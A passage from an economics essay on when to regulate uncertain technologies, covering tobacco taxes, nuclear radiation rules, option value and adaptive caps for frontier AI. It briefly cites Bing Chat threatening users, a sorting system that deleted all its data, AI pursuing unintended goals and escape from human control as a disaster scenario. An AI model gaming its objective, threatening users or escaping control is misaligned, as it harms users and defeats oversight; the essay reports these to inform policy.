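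This makes it hard to find the right level by tightening step by step. Legal sales fall whether smokers quit or find another seller, so each tax increase would have looked like a success to a regulator watching legal sales. Smokers who switched sellers no longer paid the tax and had less reason to campaign against it, which made public opposition a weaker warning that the tax was too high.

AAP's *Simple tax solution dismissed as illegal tobacco cure* reported 200 firebombings and at least three murders connected with the illegal tobacco trade, and the later Head Topics article counted more than 300 firebombings. By 2026 there was considerable pressure to cut the tobacco tax. One Nation, a far-right party, wanted to cut it by 75 percent, and Chris Minns, the Labor premier of New South Wales, also favoured lower rates. Tobacco Reporter's *Australia’s Coalition Looking to Stop Illicit Tobacco,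 Gangs* (2026) describes the opposition Coalition's September proposal to cut the tax on a pack from about A$30 to just over A$6, legalise and tax vapes, and spend A$200 million on enforcement.

The Coalition cites Parliamentary Budget Office modelling that shows the package improving the budget by about A$8 billion over four years. A tax one-fifth as high needs five times as many legal sales to raise the same revenue from cigarettes, so that gain depends on very large numbers of smokers returning to legal shops or on the new tax on vapes. If sellers passed on the whole cut, a A$50 pack would still cost about A$26, more than an illegal one, and illegal sellers could also lower their prices.

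Supporters of cutting Australia's tobacco tax point to Canada, which sharply reduced its own in 1994 in response to smuggling. Seizures of contraband fell by 94 percent within six years, according to the University of Sydney's *Three things Australia must do to end the tobacco wars* (2026), which says an official evaluation and academic studies credited mainly the tax cut. Canada stepped up enforcement at the same time. The article concedes that a cut would not close the whole price gap in Australia, but argues that every dollar off the price would help.

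The federal government has refused to cut the cigarette tax. It expects cheaper cigarettes to increase smoking, and prefers tougher enforcement. ACOSH, an Australian anti-smoking group, argues in *Senate Report on Illicit Trade Falls Short of a Lasting Solution* that a cut would make cigarettes cheaper without dismantling the criminal networks. Amber Shuhyta, the illicit tobacco commissioner, told an inquiry that she had no evidence of what a price change would do, and that countries with very different taxes also have large illicit markets.

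The latest figures give the government some support. Head Topics' *Australia's Illicit Tobacco Market Shrinks After Years of Growth, Government Data Shows* reported in November 2026 that the illicit market had shrunk by between 79 and 1,400 tonnes from a peak of 5,972, a fall of between 1 and 23 percent. The market had grown by an average of 22.6 percent a year for five years before that, and it remains very large. Authorities had closed 1,300 shops in the previous year.

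Australia probably raised its cigarette tax too far, but nobody can say at which step. Going back to an earlier rate would not bring back the earlier market, because criminal groups now have suppliers, shops and customers they lacked in 2017. Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, has acknowledged that organised crime is "entrenched", according to The Straits Times' *Australia rejects far-right call to slash cigarette taxes by 75%* (2026). The best tax today may be lower than the one that would have been best if the government had stopped earlier.

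### Radiation limits in American nuclear power

American nuclear plants are subject to a rule that can tighten without being amended. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the radiation a plant may give any member of the public to 100 millirem a year, about a third of what Americans receive from natural sources. Plants must also keep doses as far below the limit as they reasonably can, given the cost and the available technology. This principle, "as low as reasonably achievable" or ALARA, dates from the 1970s. It is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, so even a tiny dose carries a small risk.

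If every reduction in radiation does some good, regulators need to weigh cost to decide where to stop. The commission therefore puts a dollar value on avoiding each person-rem, a unit that adds up the doses of everyone exposed. The value was $1,000 in 1975 and is now about $5,000. A precaution that costs more than this per person-rem avoided isn't worth taking, so in theory ALARA has a definite optimal level of strictness.

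Jack Devanney, an engineer, argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that in practice, the rule to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) removes any cost advantage nuclear power gains over coal or gas. When nuclear power becomes cheaper, plants can afford more protection, so regulators consider further reductions in exposure reasonable, and the savings go into extra precautions. Technical progress would then tighten the requirements but never loosen them. The formal test, however, compares the cost of a precaution with its health benefit, not with what the plant can afford. Devanney's argument therefore depends on how inspectors and companies behave, which is harder to document.

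*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) examines American reactors that companies began building between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The cost per unit of capacity nearly tripled over that period, after adjusting for inflation and excluding interest. If regulation caused the increase, most of the tightening that affected these reactors came before the accident, so Hanson's mechanism cannot be the whole explanation.

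Researchers disagree about how much of the rise regulation caused. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), blamed "regulatory ratcheting" for roughly quadrupling the cost of a plant. Charles Komanoff, in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), also attributed most of the 1970s increase to stricter standards, but he saw a reason for them. With more reactors running, each one had to be safer to keep the total risk from growing. On this view, the right level of strictness was rising and regulators were following it.

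*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes less of the cost increase to regulation. It found that "soft" costs, such as the supervision of workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Soft costs and the costs of regulation overlap, however, since a rule that changes halfway through construction also requires more supervision. Many of the expensive new rules of the 1970s dealt with fires, earthquakes and loss of cooling, not with the small routine doses that ALARA covers, so regulation could have caused most of the increase even if ALARA caused little of it.

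Attempts to loosen the principle failed for a long time. In 2015 several petitioners asked the commission to abandon the linear no-threshold model, and in 2021 it refused. The refusal had scientific support. In 2018 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an expert body, had reviewed recent studies and judged that most of them gave the model at least some support. Studies of very low doses cannot settle whether the model is correct, because the predicted number of extra cancers is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

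The reversal came in May 2025, when President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which described the model and ALARA as flawed. He directed the commission to reconsider both and consider fixed limits instead, and to propose rules within nine months and issue final ones within eighteen, by November 2026. In January 2026 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, dropped ALARA from the Energy Department's directives, which cover its laboratories and some experimental reactors.

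A fixed limit would end the ratchet, because a plant that met it would have no duty to go further. Owners of existing plants have already paid for their shielding and filters and cannot get that money back, so in Levmore's terms they have the least to gain from repeal. Companies that want to build new reactors would save more, and some of them will compete with the existing plants.

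## The cost of acting too early and the cost of acting too late

A regulator who acts early on an uncertain technology may force companies to spend money for nothing, while one who waits may allow harm that nobody can undo. Changing the rule later does not reverse either mistake. For example, nuclear plants would not recover what they have already spent on shielding if radiation limits were loosened, and tightening the limits would not cure people who already have cancer.

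Economists use option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, to weigh the costs of acting too early and too late. Option value can count against an early rule that requires unrecoverable spending or in favor of one that prevents permanent harm, since both the spending and the harm close off a choice.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

The idea entered environmental economics through the question of whether to build on wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a wilderness whose value people will understand better in future. If society preserves the land, it can still build there later, but building destroys the wilderness for good. Preservation is worth more than the average estimate of its benefits because it lets society use what it learns. Arrow and Fisher called the extra amount quasi-option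 value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

For pollution, this seems to favour acting early, but Pindyck (1998) pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that regulation can be irreversible too. If a coal-burning power station has to install equipment to clean its smoke, the money is sunk, meaning the owner cannot recover it when the rule ends. Waiting to regulate then keeps an option open, just as leaving the wilderness alone does. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis that ignores both effects will overvalue rules with large sunk costs and undervalue preventing permanent damage.

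Theory alone does not settle which effect is stronger. Pindyck describes work by the economist Charles Kolstad on a pollutant that never disappears. The prospect of learning more is a reason to pollute less now if cleanup has no sunk cost, but it could be a reason to pollute less or more if the cost is partly sunk.

### A rule now or a rule later

Suppose a new technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. The regulator can adopt a rule now or wait one period, by which time everybody will know whether the technology is dangerous.

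Complying with the rule costs 100, whenever the rule starts. If the technology turns out to be safe, the regulator repeals the rule, and companies recover a quarter of their spending and lose the other 75. If the technology is dangerous, it does 500 of harm in each period without the rule. If the regulator adopts the rule after one period, it can repair half of that harm, and the other 250 is permanent.

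| Choice | Cost if dangerous | Cost if safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule now, repealed if safe | 100 | 75 | 80 |
| Wait, then adopt the rule if dangerous | 350 | 0 | 70 |
| Never adopt the rule | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |

Waiting is better than adopting the rule immediately, by 10, because it avoids spending money on a technology that is probably safe. A regulator that compared only the first and last rows would miss this and adopt the rule at once.

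If the technology is dangerous, companies end up paying the 100 whether the rule comes now or later, so that cost does not affect the choice. What matters is the permanent harm from waiting and the wasted spending from acting. The regulator should act now if

chance of danger × permanent harm > chance of safety × sunk cost

In the example, the left side is 50 and the right side is 60. The next table changes one number at a time.

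| Change | Expected permanent harm from waiting | Expected waste from acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60 | Wait |
| Chance of danger 30% instead of 20% | 75 | 52.5 | Act now |
| Sunk share of the cost 50% instead of 75% | 50 | 40 | Act now |
| Permanent share of the harm 80% instead of 50% | 80 | 60 | Act now |

The choice flips if the chance of danger rises above about 23 percent, the sunk share falls below 62.5 percent, or the permanent share of the harm rises above 60 percent. The larger the possible harm, the less sure the regulator has to be before acting. If the harm were forty times as large, with half of it still permanent, the regulator should act on any chance of danger above about 0.7 percent.

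Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a fuller example with discounting. A policy costing 2 billion dollars would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton that has built up does 20 dollars of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will settle at either 10 or 30, with equal probability. Waiting ten years is better than acting now by 87 million dollars, even though the policy's expected benefit is 2.5 billion dollars and an ordinary analysis would recommend it. If the pollutant disappears half as fast, which makes the damage more permanent, acting now is better by 162 million. Acting now is also better, by 98 million, if the government can recover 90 percent of the cost by reversing the policy.

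More uncertainty strengthened the case for waiting. When Pindyck changed the possible damage from 10 or 30 dollars to 0 or 40, the advantage of waiting rose from 87 to 506 million dollars. The government adopts the policy anyway if the damage turns out to be high, so only the low outcome, in which early spending would have been a mistake, affects the timing. This reasoning doesn't carry over to sudden disasters, because in the model damage continues at the familiar rate until the ten years are over.

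Waiting also helps only if the regulator learns something. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whatever society decides about the land. If the regulator in the example learned nothing, waiting and then adopting the rule would cost 150 on average, and adopting it now would cost 100. With learning, the best choice costs 70, so the information is worth up to 30. In practice, what a regulator learns may depend on what it does. Callander argues that people learn about a technology by using it, which is a reason to allow some use. If companies keep their problems to themselves, the regulator has a reason to require reports.

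Finally, the example assumes that the regulator can change course. If it could not repeal the rule, the whole 100 would be sunk, and waiting would be better by 30 instead of 10. If it could not adopt a rule later, waiting would mean never having one, at an average cost of 200. Much of the debate about frontier AI is over whether regulators are more likely to be unable to repeal a rule or unable to adopt one later.

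### Waiting under existing law

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research organisation that favours market solutions, recommends "strategic forbearance" in comments to the White House science office. It argues that nobody can yet know how people will use AI, so rules written for AI now will ban useful things and miss harmful ones. It says that laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already apply to AI, and that new rules would impose costs that companies cannot recover, with the heaviest burden on small firms. It expects ordinary use to produce the evidence for better rules. ICLE concludes that agencies should enforce existing law, grant waivers, run pilot programmes and collect data before they write detailed requirements.

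Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies an idea from finance to regulation. A regulator that holds its authority in reserve has something valuable, just as a company does when it has the right to invest later. Rinehart adds that the US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI.

Early AI rules have tended to become outdated, which supports the case for waiting. Leicht observes in *A Moving Target* that the drafters of the EU's AI Act repeatedly wrote rules for the technology of the day, which then changed. California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. That fixed threshold would have missed a leading model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released within months, after apparently spending less than 6 million dollars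 on the final training run of its base model (Winter and Bullock 2026, *Radical Optionality*).

ICLE's main precedent is commercial spaceflight. A 2004 law, which Congress later extended, barred the aviation regulator from setting rules to protect the people on board until 2023 unless there was a serious incident. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and obtain their consent. ICLE credits this policy with helping to create a thriving industry and giving the regulator enough flight data to base its rules on evidence.

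The comparison with space tourism is weaker for the worst AI harms, because the victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have chosen the risk as space tourists do. The spaceflight regulator also kept its power to license launches and protect everybody else, whereas ICLE would leave agencies to act on harms that have been demonstrated.

Forbearance works best when harm is visible early and can be put right. A company that uses a biased hiring program can compensate the applicants and change the program, so fairly little of the harm is permanent. Nobody can put right the harm from a pandemic in this way. Rinehart answers that detection matters more than prevention if the worry is human extinction, but detection helps only if there is time to respond. Existing law may also have gaps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. Winter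 and Bullock think that releasing a model this capable without warning would probably have been legal and might have caused significant harm.

ICLE also wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies design and train AI models. This is hard to reconcile with option value. Winter and Bullock make the same objection to a 2025 proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a broad ban would probably last even if it proved to be a mistake. ICLE recommends that AI regulations expire unless lawmakers renew them, and the same reasoning supports an expiry date for a ban on state regulations.

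### How much evidence to demand first

Holding off on regulation relies on evidence, and some researchers doubt that enough of it will appear without a rule. The dispute sharpened in 2024, when critics of SB 1047 argued that lawmakers should not act on harms that nobody had observed. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. The newsletter Transformer read many such calls as implying that policy should leave catastrophic risks from AI models alone because there was no evidence yet that the models might pose them.

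In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and unprecedented disasters leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

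Companies may even avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a dangerous design can hurt the company in court. If no rule requires developers to record dangers, keeping quiet may be legally safer for them. In that case, waiting will not by itself produce the information that Arrow and Fisher's argument depends on.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems. Process regulation sets procedures they must follow, such as registering a model, assessing its risks or reporting incidents. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence. They list 15 process measures, including independent assessments, protection for whistleblowers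 and documented procedures for shutting systems down.

A reporting duty is a good answer to the demand for proof. In the example, a duty that revealed the truth would be worth 30 if nothing would be learned without it. The duty might well cost far less than that, since the full rule costs 100.

Casper and colleagues expect objections that the measures are burdensome and a slippery slope. They reply that the large developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. But rules can also tighten through lobbying and habit. Some of the 15 measures also impose burdens beyond paperwork. One would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could greatly increase what the company has to pay after an accident.

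Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later said that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose. The article later acknowledged that several had unlisted affiliations. These ties are a reason to check the researchers' argument carefully, but they do not refute it. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas the evidence on AI catastrophes is still thin.

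Separating process rules from substantive rules resolves much of the disagreement, since the seventeen objected mainly to highly committal policy, and process rules commit a government to little. People can still disagree about how much evidence a substantive rule needs, and no single standard fits every risk. In the example, the regulator needed a 23 percent chance of danger to act against the smaller harm and less than 1 percent to act against the larger one.

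### Choosing by the worst case

Some scholars would act on catastrophic risks without waiting for better estimates. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues for a rule called maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The argument has four steps:

1. AI may cause a catastrophe. Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more.
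2. Nobody can calculate this risk precisely.
3. When a risk of catastrophe is more than trivial and nobody can calculate it, policymakers should use maximin.
4. Regulation makes the worst outcome less bad, so policymakers should regulate now.

In the example, the worst possible cost is 100 if the regulator acts now and 350 if it waits, so acting now is the maximin choice. This holds whether the chance of danger is 20 percent or one in a million, because maximin does not use probabilities.

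Maximin is attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, but it can rule out nearly everything, since almost any new technology could lead to some imaginable disaster. Winter and Bullock object that strict versions of precaution also ignore the harm that regulation does. Advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or nuclear war, and restrictions in democracies might leave the research to authoritarian states.

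If such possibilities count, maximin may recommend the opposite policy. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that would do 5,000 of harm and that only the unregulated technology could stop. The worst outcome of acting now is then more than 5,000 of harm, and maximin recommends waiting. Its recommendation therefore depends on which disasters the regulator thinks to include.

Tokson's position is milder than this. He applies maximin only when the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial, and he accepts that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers judged that it would prevent more benefit than harm. But these conditions require the rough probabilities that maximin leaves out. Maximin also gives little guidance on how strict a law should be. If each tightening makes the worst outcome a little less bad, following maximin means choosing the strictest law available, yet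 Tokson's example of a good start is SB 1047, which he describes as a set of basic safety requirements.

Tokson has a more persuasive argument against the claim that the risk of extinction is impossible to estimate. He suggests breaking the risk into steps that have precedents, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying them. AI already beats people at chess and many other tasks. AI systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend. For example, one system trained to sort data quickly deleted it all. Humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

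The result would be very rough. If each of three steps has a probability between 10 and 50 percent, their product is between 0.1 and 12.5 percent. Still, most of that range is above the 0.7 percent at which the regulator in the example should act against the larger harm. If Tokson is right that such estimates are meaningful, an ordinary comparison of expected costs already supports some early regulation, and he does not need maximin.

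### Building the power to regulate before using it

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, agree with ICLE that heavy restrictions are premature but would use the waiting time very differently. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, presented Winter and Bullock's strategy of "radical optionality" in his newsletter *Import AI 456* as a third way between regulating and not regulating.

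The strategy makes four assumptions. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to control them. A technology with this much military importance will eventually need some government oversight. It takes years to build an institution that can provide it. A government that begins hiring only when the danger is obvious will therefore be too late, and may then regulate clumsily.

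Winter and Bullock want governments to start at once on the measures that cost companies little. These include requiring developers to report on their models, protecting employees who reveal dangers, testing models, preventing their theft and hiring experts. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the expense, and Winter and Bullock would accept an almost unlimited amount of it. They also favour definitions that an agency can update without a new law.

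Preparation matters because waiting is reasonable only for a government that can act quickly. In the example so far, a regulator that waits always adopts the rule as soon as it learns of the danger. If it failed to, a dangerous technology would cost 1,000 instead of 350. Acting now is the better choice if the chance of failure is above about 8 percent. With an even chance of failure, waiting would cost 135 on average, compared with 80 for acting now. If preparation reduced the chance of failure to 5 percent, waiting would cost an average of 76.5 and would again be slightly better.

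The argument for nearly unlimited spending is weaker. Winter and Bullock write that the stakes are so high that even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify a measure's cost many times over. This resembles the precautionary reasoning that they reject when it supports restrictions. Money and skilled officials could be used elsewhere, including to reduce the same risk in other ways.

A more familiar objection is that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) says he cannot promise that regulators won't do this, but he argues that elected politicians should supervise the agencies and that gathering information and hiring experts are hard to abuse. A reader of his article thought it would be much harder to build an expert staff after the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

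Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan because they worry about abuse. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company over a contract. But they say that in the classic disaster scenarios, such as a system escaping human control, quick executive action matters most. Under their plan, officials might learn of such a danger early and have no legal way to stop it.

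The strategy also depends on someone using the powers in time. Winter and Bullock cite the difficulty of passing federal laws as a reason not to block state rules, but that difficulty also makes it risky to leave strict federal rules until later. One remedy they mention is a rule that takes effect automatically when a specified event occurs. Lawmakers would have to agree on the event while the danger is still uncertain, but they would not have to pass a new law during a crisis.

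## Caps that rise with evidence, and test periods before release

A government can partly avoid choosing between acting too early and too late by permitting a new technology on a small scale and letting its use grow as evidence of its safety comes in. Economists have studied two ways to do this, a cap on scale that rises over time and a test on a limited number of users before general release. Both limit a quantity instead of taxing a harm, and which approach works better depends on the kind of harm.

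### Taxes and limits under uncertainty

A regulator that wants less pollution can tax each ton a company emits or limit the number of tons. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the choice makes no difference, because for any limit there is a tax that leads the company to emit the same amount. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked what happens when the regulator is unsure how much the company gains from the activity. A tax then fixes the price of an extra ton but leaves the total uncertain, while a limit fixes the total but may prevent an extra ton that would have been worth a great deal to the company.

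Let *k* be how fast the company's gain from one more unit falls as the activity grows, and *h* how fast the harm from one more unit rises. Let σ be the regulator's uncertainty about the company's gain, as a standard deviation. For a harmful activity, Weitzman's formula is

expected advantage of the tax = σ² × (k − h) / 2k²

The tax is better if *k* is larger than *h*, and the limit is better if *h* is larger. Suppose that *k* is 1 and *h* is 4, and that each unit is worth 2 more to the company than the regulator expected. The company should expand by 0.4 units, but it expands by 2 under the tax and not at all under the limit. The tax therefore misses by 1.6 and the limit by 0.4. Because the loss to society grows with the square of the miss, the loss is sixteen times as large under the tax. Bourany (2023) points out in *Price vs Quantity* that uncertainty about the size of the harm does not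 appear in the formula. The company ignores that harm under either policy, so the uncertainty causes the same loss in both cases.

Weitzman gives the example of a disaster that requires a certain number of rescue flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would get each flight at the lowest cost, but nobody would know in advance how many aircraft would come. People would die if too few came, and extra ones would be useless, so ordering the number needed is better.

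Some features of frontier AI favour a limit over a tax. The harm may rise steeply if a slightly more capable model can help with a weapon when its predecessor could not. Companies' heavy spending on each new model suggests that they expect the gains from greater scale to continue, so a tax set slightly too low might barely slow them. It is also easier to check whether a company has trained a model above a certain size than to measure the damage the model will do. Weitzman gives the similar example of an open-pit mine, where pollution is hard to measure but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

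The argument is weaker for harms that grow steadily with use, such as small frauds, where *h* is low and a tax or liability for damage may work well. Weitzman's comparison also assumes that the regulator cannot change its choice for a while. If it could adjust a tax continually and companies responded at once, the difference between a tax and a cap would disappear, but the speed of AI development makes that unlikely.

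### A hard limit when the developer knows more

Companies learn about a technology as they develop it, and regulators often don't know what they learn. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the rule that does best in the worst case, whatever the developer might learn. In their model, a single developer raises the scale of a technology, such as the computing power that goes into an AI model or the number of people who use it, and cannot reverse the increase. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer privately gathers evidence about which it is. Whatever the evidence, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, for example because it does not bear all the harm.

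This approach applies worst-case reasoning more narrowly than Tokson's maximin rule. The regulator still uses its own estimate of the chance of harm, and plans for the worst case only in what the developer may discover.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful. At scale *l*, society gains *l* if the technology is beneficial and loses *l* + *l*²/15 if it is harmful. The developer gains or loses only *l*, because other people bear the rest of the harm. It expects to gain 0.6 from each unit (0.8 − 0.2) at every scale, so it always wants to expand. Society's expected gain is 0.6*l* − *l*²/75, which peaks at a scale of 22.5 and turns negative above 45.

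A constant tax does not solve this problem. With a tax of 0.5 per unit, the developer still gains 0.1 on each unit and never stops. A tax of 0.7 would deter it today. But if a small trial left the developer 90 percent sure that the technology was beneficial, it would expect 0.8 per unit, more than the tax, and would never stop, whereas society would want it to stop at 60. The regulator cannot tell which situation applies.

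Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best rule is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on each step, and a limit the developer may not pass. If the regulator cares about harms and benefits but not revenue, the limit in the example is 22.5. If it values revenue as much as any other gain, the limit rises to 45, because the fee collects what the developer expects to earn.

If there is no tax below the limit, the developer stops early only when the news is bad enough that society would want it to stop too, because the developer always wants to go at least as far as society does. A tax on each step could lead a developer with fairly good news to stop just to avoid the tax.

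At the limit, the developer's beliefs no longer matter. This protects society from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer is confident enough to want to continue but not confident enough for society to want it to. In the example, a developer that put the chance of harm at 30 percent would continue past 22.5, although society would want it to stop at 10.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also derived the worst case without a hard limit. Conclusive bad news could arrive at any moment, and each stretch without it makes the developer just confident enough to continue. The expected loss to society can then grow without bound, even if both sides dislike risk. This is plausible for technologies with rare, extreme harms, since every year without a catastrophe reassures the developer a little. A tax that rises steeply enough with scale also prevents the worst losses, and a hard limit is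 the extreme form of such a tax.

The drawback of this protection is that the limit also stops developers with excellent reasons for confidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who wants the best guarantee cannot design a rule that lets strongly optimistic developers through and stops weakly optimistic ones. But if the regulator gets its own evidence as the technology develops, the best limit changes with the regulator's beliefs, and only with those. In the example, the limit would rise from 22.5 to 60 if the regulator's estimate of the chance of harm fell from 20 to 10 percent, and drop to 3.75 if the estimate rose to 40 percent. These figures ignore the value of learning more, which would be a reason to set the limit somewhat higher. The developer's assurances do not change the limit unless the regulator can check them, which makes the regulator's own expertise valuable.

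### A speed limit for learning by use and by waiting

In the 2024 model, people learn about a technology only by developing it. But some side effects appear only with time, whatever the technology's scale. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. Scaling up and waiting both produce evidence, but scaling up cannot be undone and waiting delays the benefits.

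The rule they propose is an adaptive speed limit. It consists of a cap for each date,

c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ c_T

and each cap depends only on what the regulator has learned by then from the scale reached and the time passed. The developer pays nothing as long as it stays at or below the current cap, and may not exceed it. The caps never fall, since lowering one would achieve nothing if the developer cannot scale back down. To find them, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information.

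This example uses the same technology over three dates, with gains and losses now arising at each date and no discounting. Before date 2, the regulator receives new evidence. There is a 75 percent chance that the evidence is reassuring and lowers the chance of harm from 20 to 10 percent. Otherwise it is worrying and raises the chance of harm to 50 percent, where it stays. After a reassuring result, the regulator receives more evidence before date 3. There is a 90 percent chance that this evidence lowers the chance of harm to about 6 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it raises it to 50 percent.

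| Date | Evidence | Chance of harm | Best scale for that date alone | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | 20% | 22.5 | 10 |
| 2 | Reassuring | 10% | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | Worrying | 50% | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | Reassuring twice | 6% | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | Reassuring, then worrying | 50% | 0 | 40 |

The cap at date 1 is less than half the scale that would be best for that date alone. An extra unit at date 1 brings an immediate gain. But there is a 25 percent chance that the evidence will be worrying, and the unit will then do harm at both later dates. If the evidence is reassuring, the unit makes no difference later, because the regulator will want to go beyond it anyway. The cap is the level at which the gain and the later harm are equal:

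0.6 − 0.4 × c₁/15 − 0.25 × 2 × c₁/15 = 0

This gives a cap of 10. The same reasoning gives 40 at date 2. At date 3 there is no later date to protect, so the cap is the best scale for that date.

Over the three dates, these caps yield an expected gain to society of 51. Caps set without considering the future would yield about 43, and the best fixed cap would yield about 20. If the developer faced no restrictions and went straight to a scale of 120 at date 1, society's expected loss would be 360.

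The best first cap can be higher when evidence comes from use. Suppose the evidence before date 2 arrives only if the scale at date 1 is at least 15. Allowing 15 instead of 10 lowers the expected gain only from 51 to 50.25, and most of that gain depends on the evidence.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this speed limit gives the best possible guarantee, whatever the developer learns privately. The developer's exact preferences don't matter either, as long as it weighs society's gains more heavily, or society's losses more lightly, than society does. The proof has two halves. First, no rule can guarantee more than 51 in the example, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can do better than the regulator running the technology itself.

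The speed limit also never delivers less than the regulator's own choice of scale would. A developer that goes all the way to each cap produces exactly what the regulator would have chosen. Some of these developers will privately be more confident than the regulator and others less, but on average their beliefs match the regulator's. A developer stays below a cap because it sees value in keeping the scale low until more evidence arrives. Since it takes the harm less seriously than society does, society must value that caution at least as much. If the developer in the example privately discovered before date 2 that the technology was harmful, it would stay at 10 although the cap had risen to 40, and society would lose about 17 at that date instead of about 147.

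The second theorem shows that if the developer can choose only from a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that is also time-consistent. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has reason to replace it, meaning that at no point would another rule be at least as good in every case and better in some. A promise to permit 120 at date 3 whatever happened would not be time-consistent, because the regulator would want to break it after a worrying result.

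Some other rules give the same guarantee at the start. They must ban any scale above the caps and must not make it cheaper to stop short than to reach a cap, but they may include a bonus for reaching one. Only the plain cap gives the regulator no reason to cancel anything once development is under way. Under the other rules, the regulator would gain by cancelling the bonus, because a developer with bad private news would then be more willing to stop.

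Levmore wanted advocates to commit to an announced final level, but worried that a later legislature could ignore it. The speed limit partly solves this problem because it requires only promises that the regulator will still want to keep. But the theorem assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, so a new government that cares less about the harm, or more about the industry, could still raise the caps without evidence.

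Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slowing down can give people time to make a technology safer, through research or new institutions. Their model can include this by letting a harmful technology become beneficial at some rate, which is lower at larger scales because harms are then harder to fix. This makes waiting more valuable, and a suitably adjusted speed limit remains the best rule.

### What goes up at each step

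Levmore describes regulating an already widespread activity with a mild first rule, then adopting stricter ones if new evidence justifies them. Koh and Sanguanmoo's models instead start with a strict cap, which each round of evidence may justify loosening.

The difference matters most when the evidence is poor. A regulator that has learned nothing keeps its current rule, which is lax under stepwise tightening and strict under a speed limit. Because years without a disaster provide little evidence about the risk of a rare one, a regulator that needs proof of danger before it tightens may wait indefinitely, and a developer that needs proof of safety before it expands may be stuck at a low cap just as long. Which error is worse depends on how the permanent harm a lax rule could allow compares with the benefits lost under a strict one.

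A company under a tightening rule gains by hiding evidence of harm, whereas a company at its cap gains by producing evidence of safety. The second incentive is more useful to a regulator, although it also encourages companies to choose tests that make them look safe. Companies at the cap will also lobby to raise it whatever the evidence shows. Weitzman observed that a tax set by an agency may be more flexible than a limit set by a legislature, but also more likely to be influenced by special interests. The same would be true of a cap that an agency could raise on its own.

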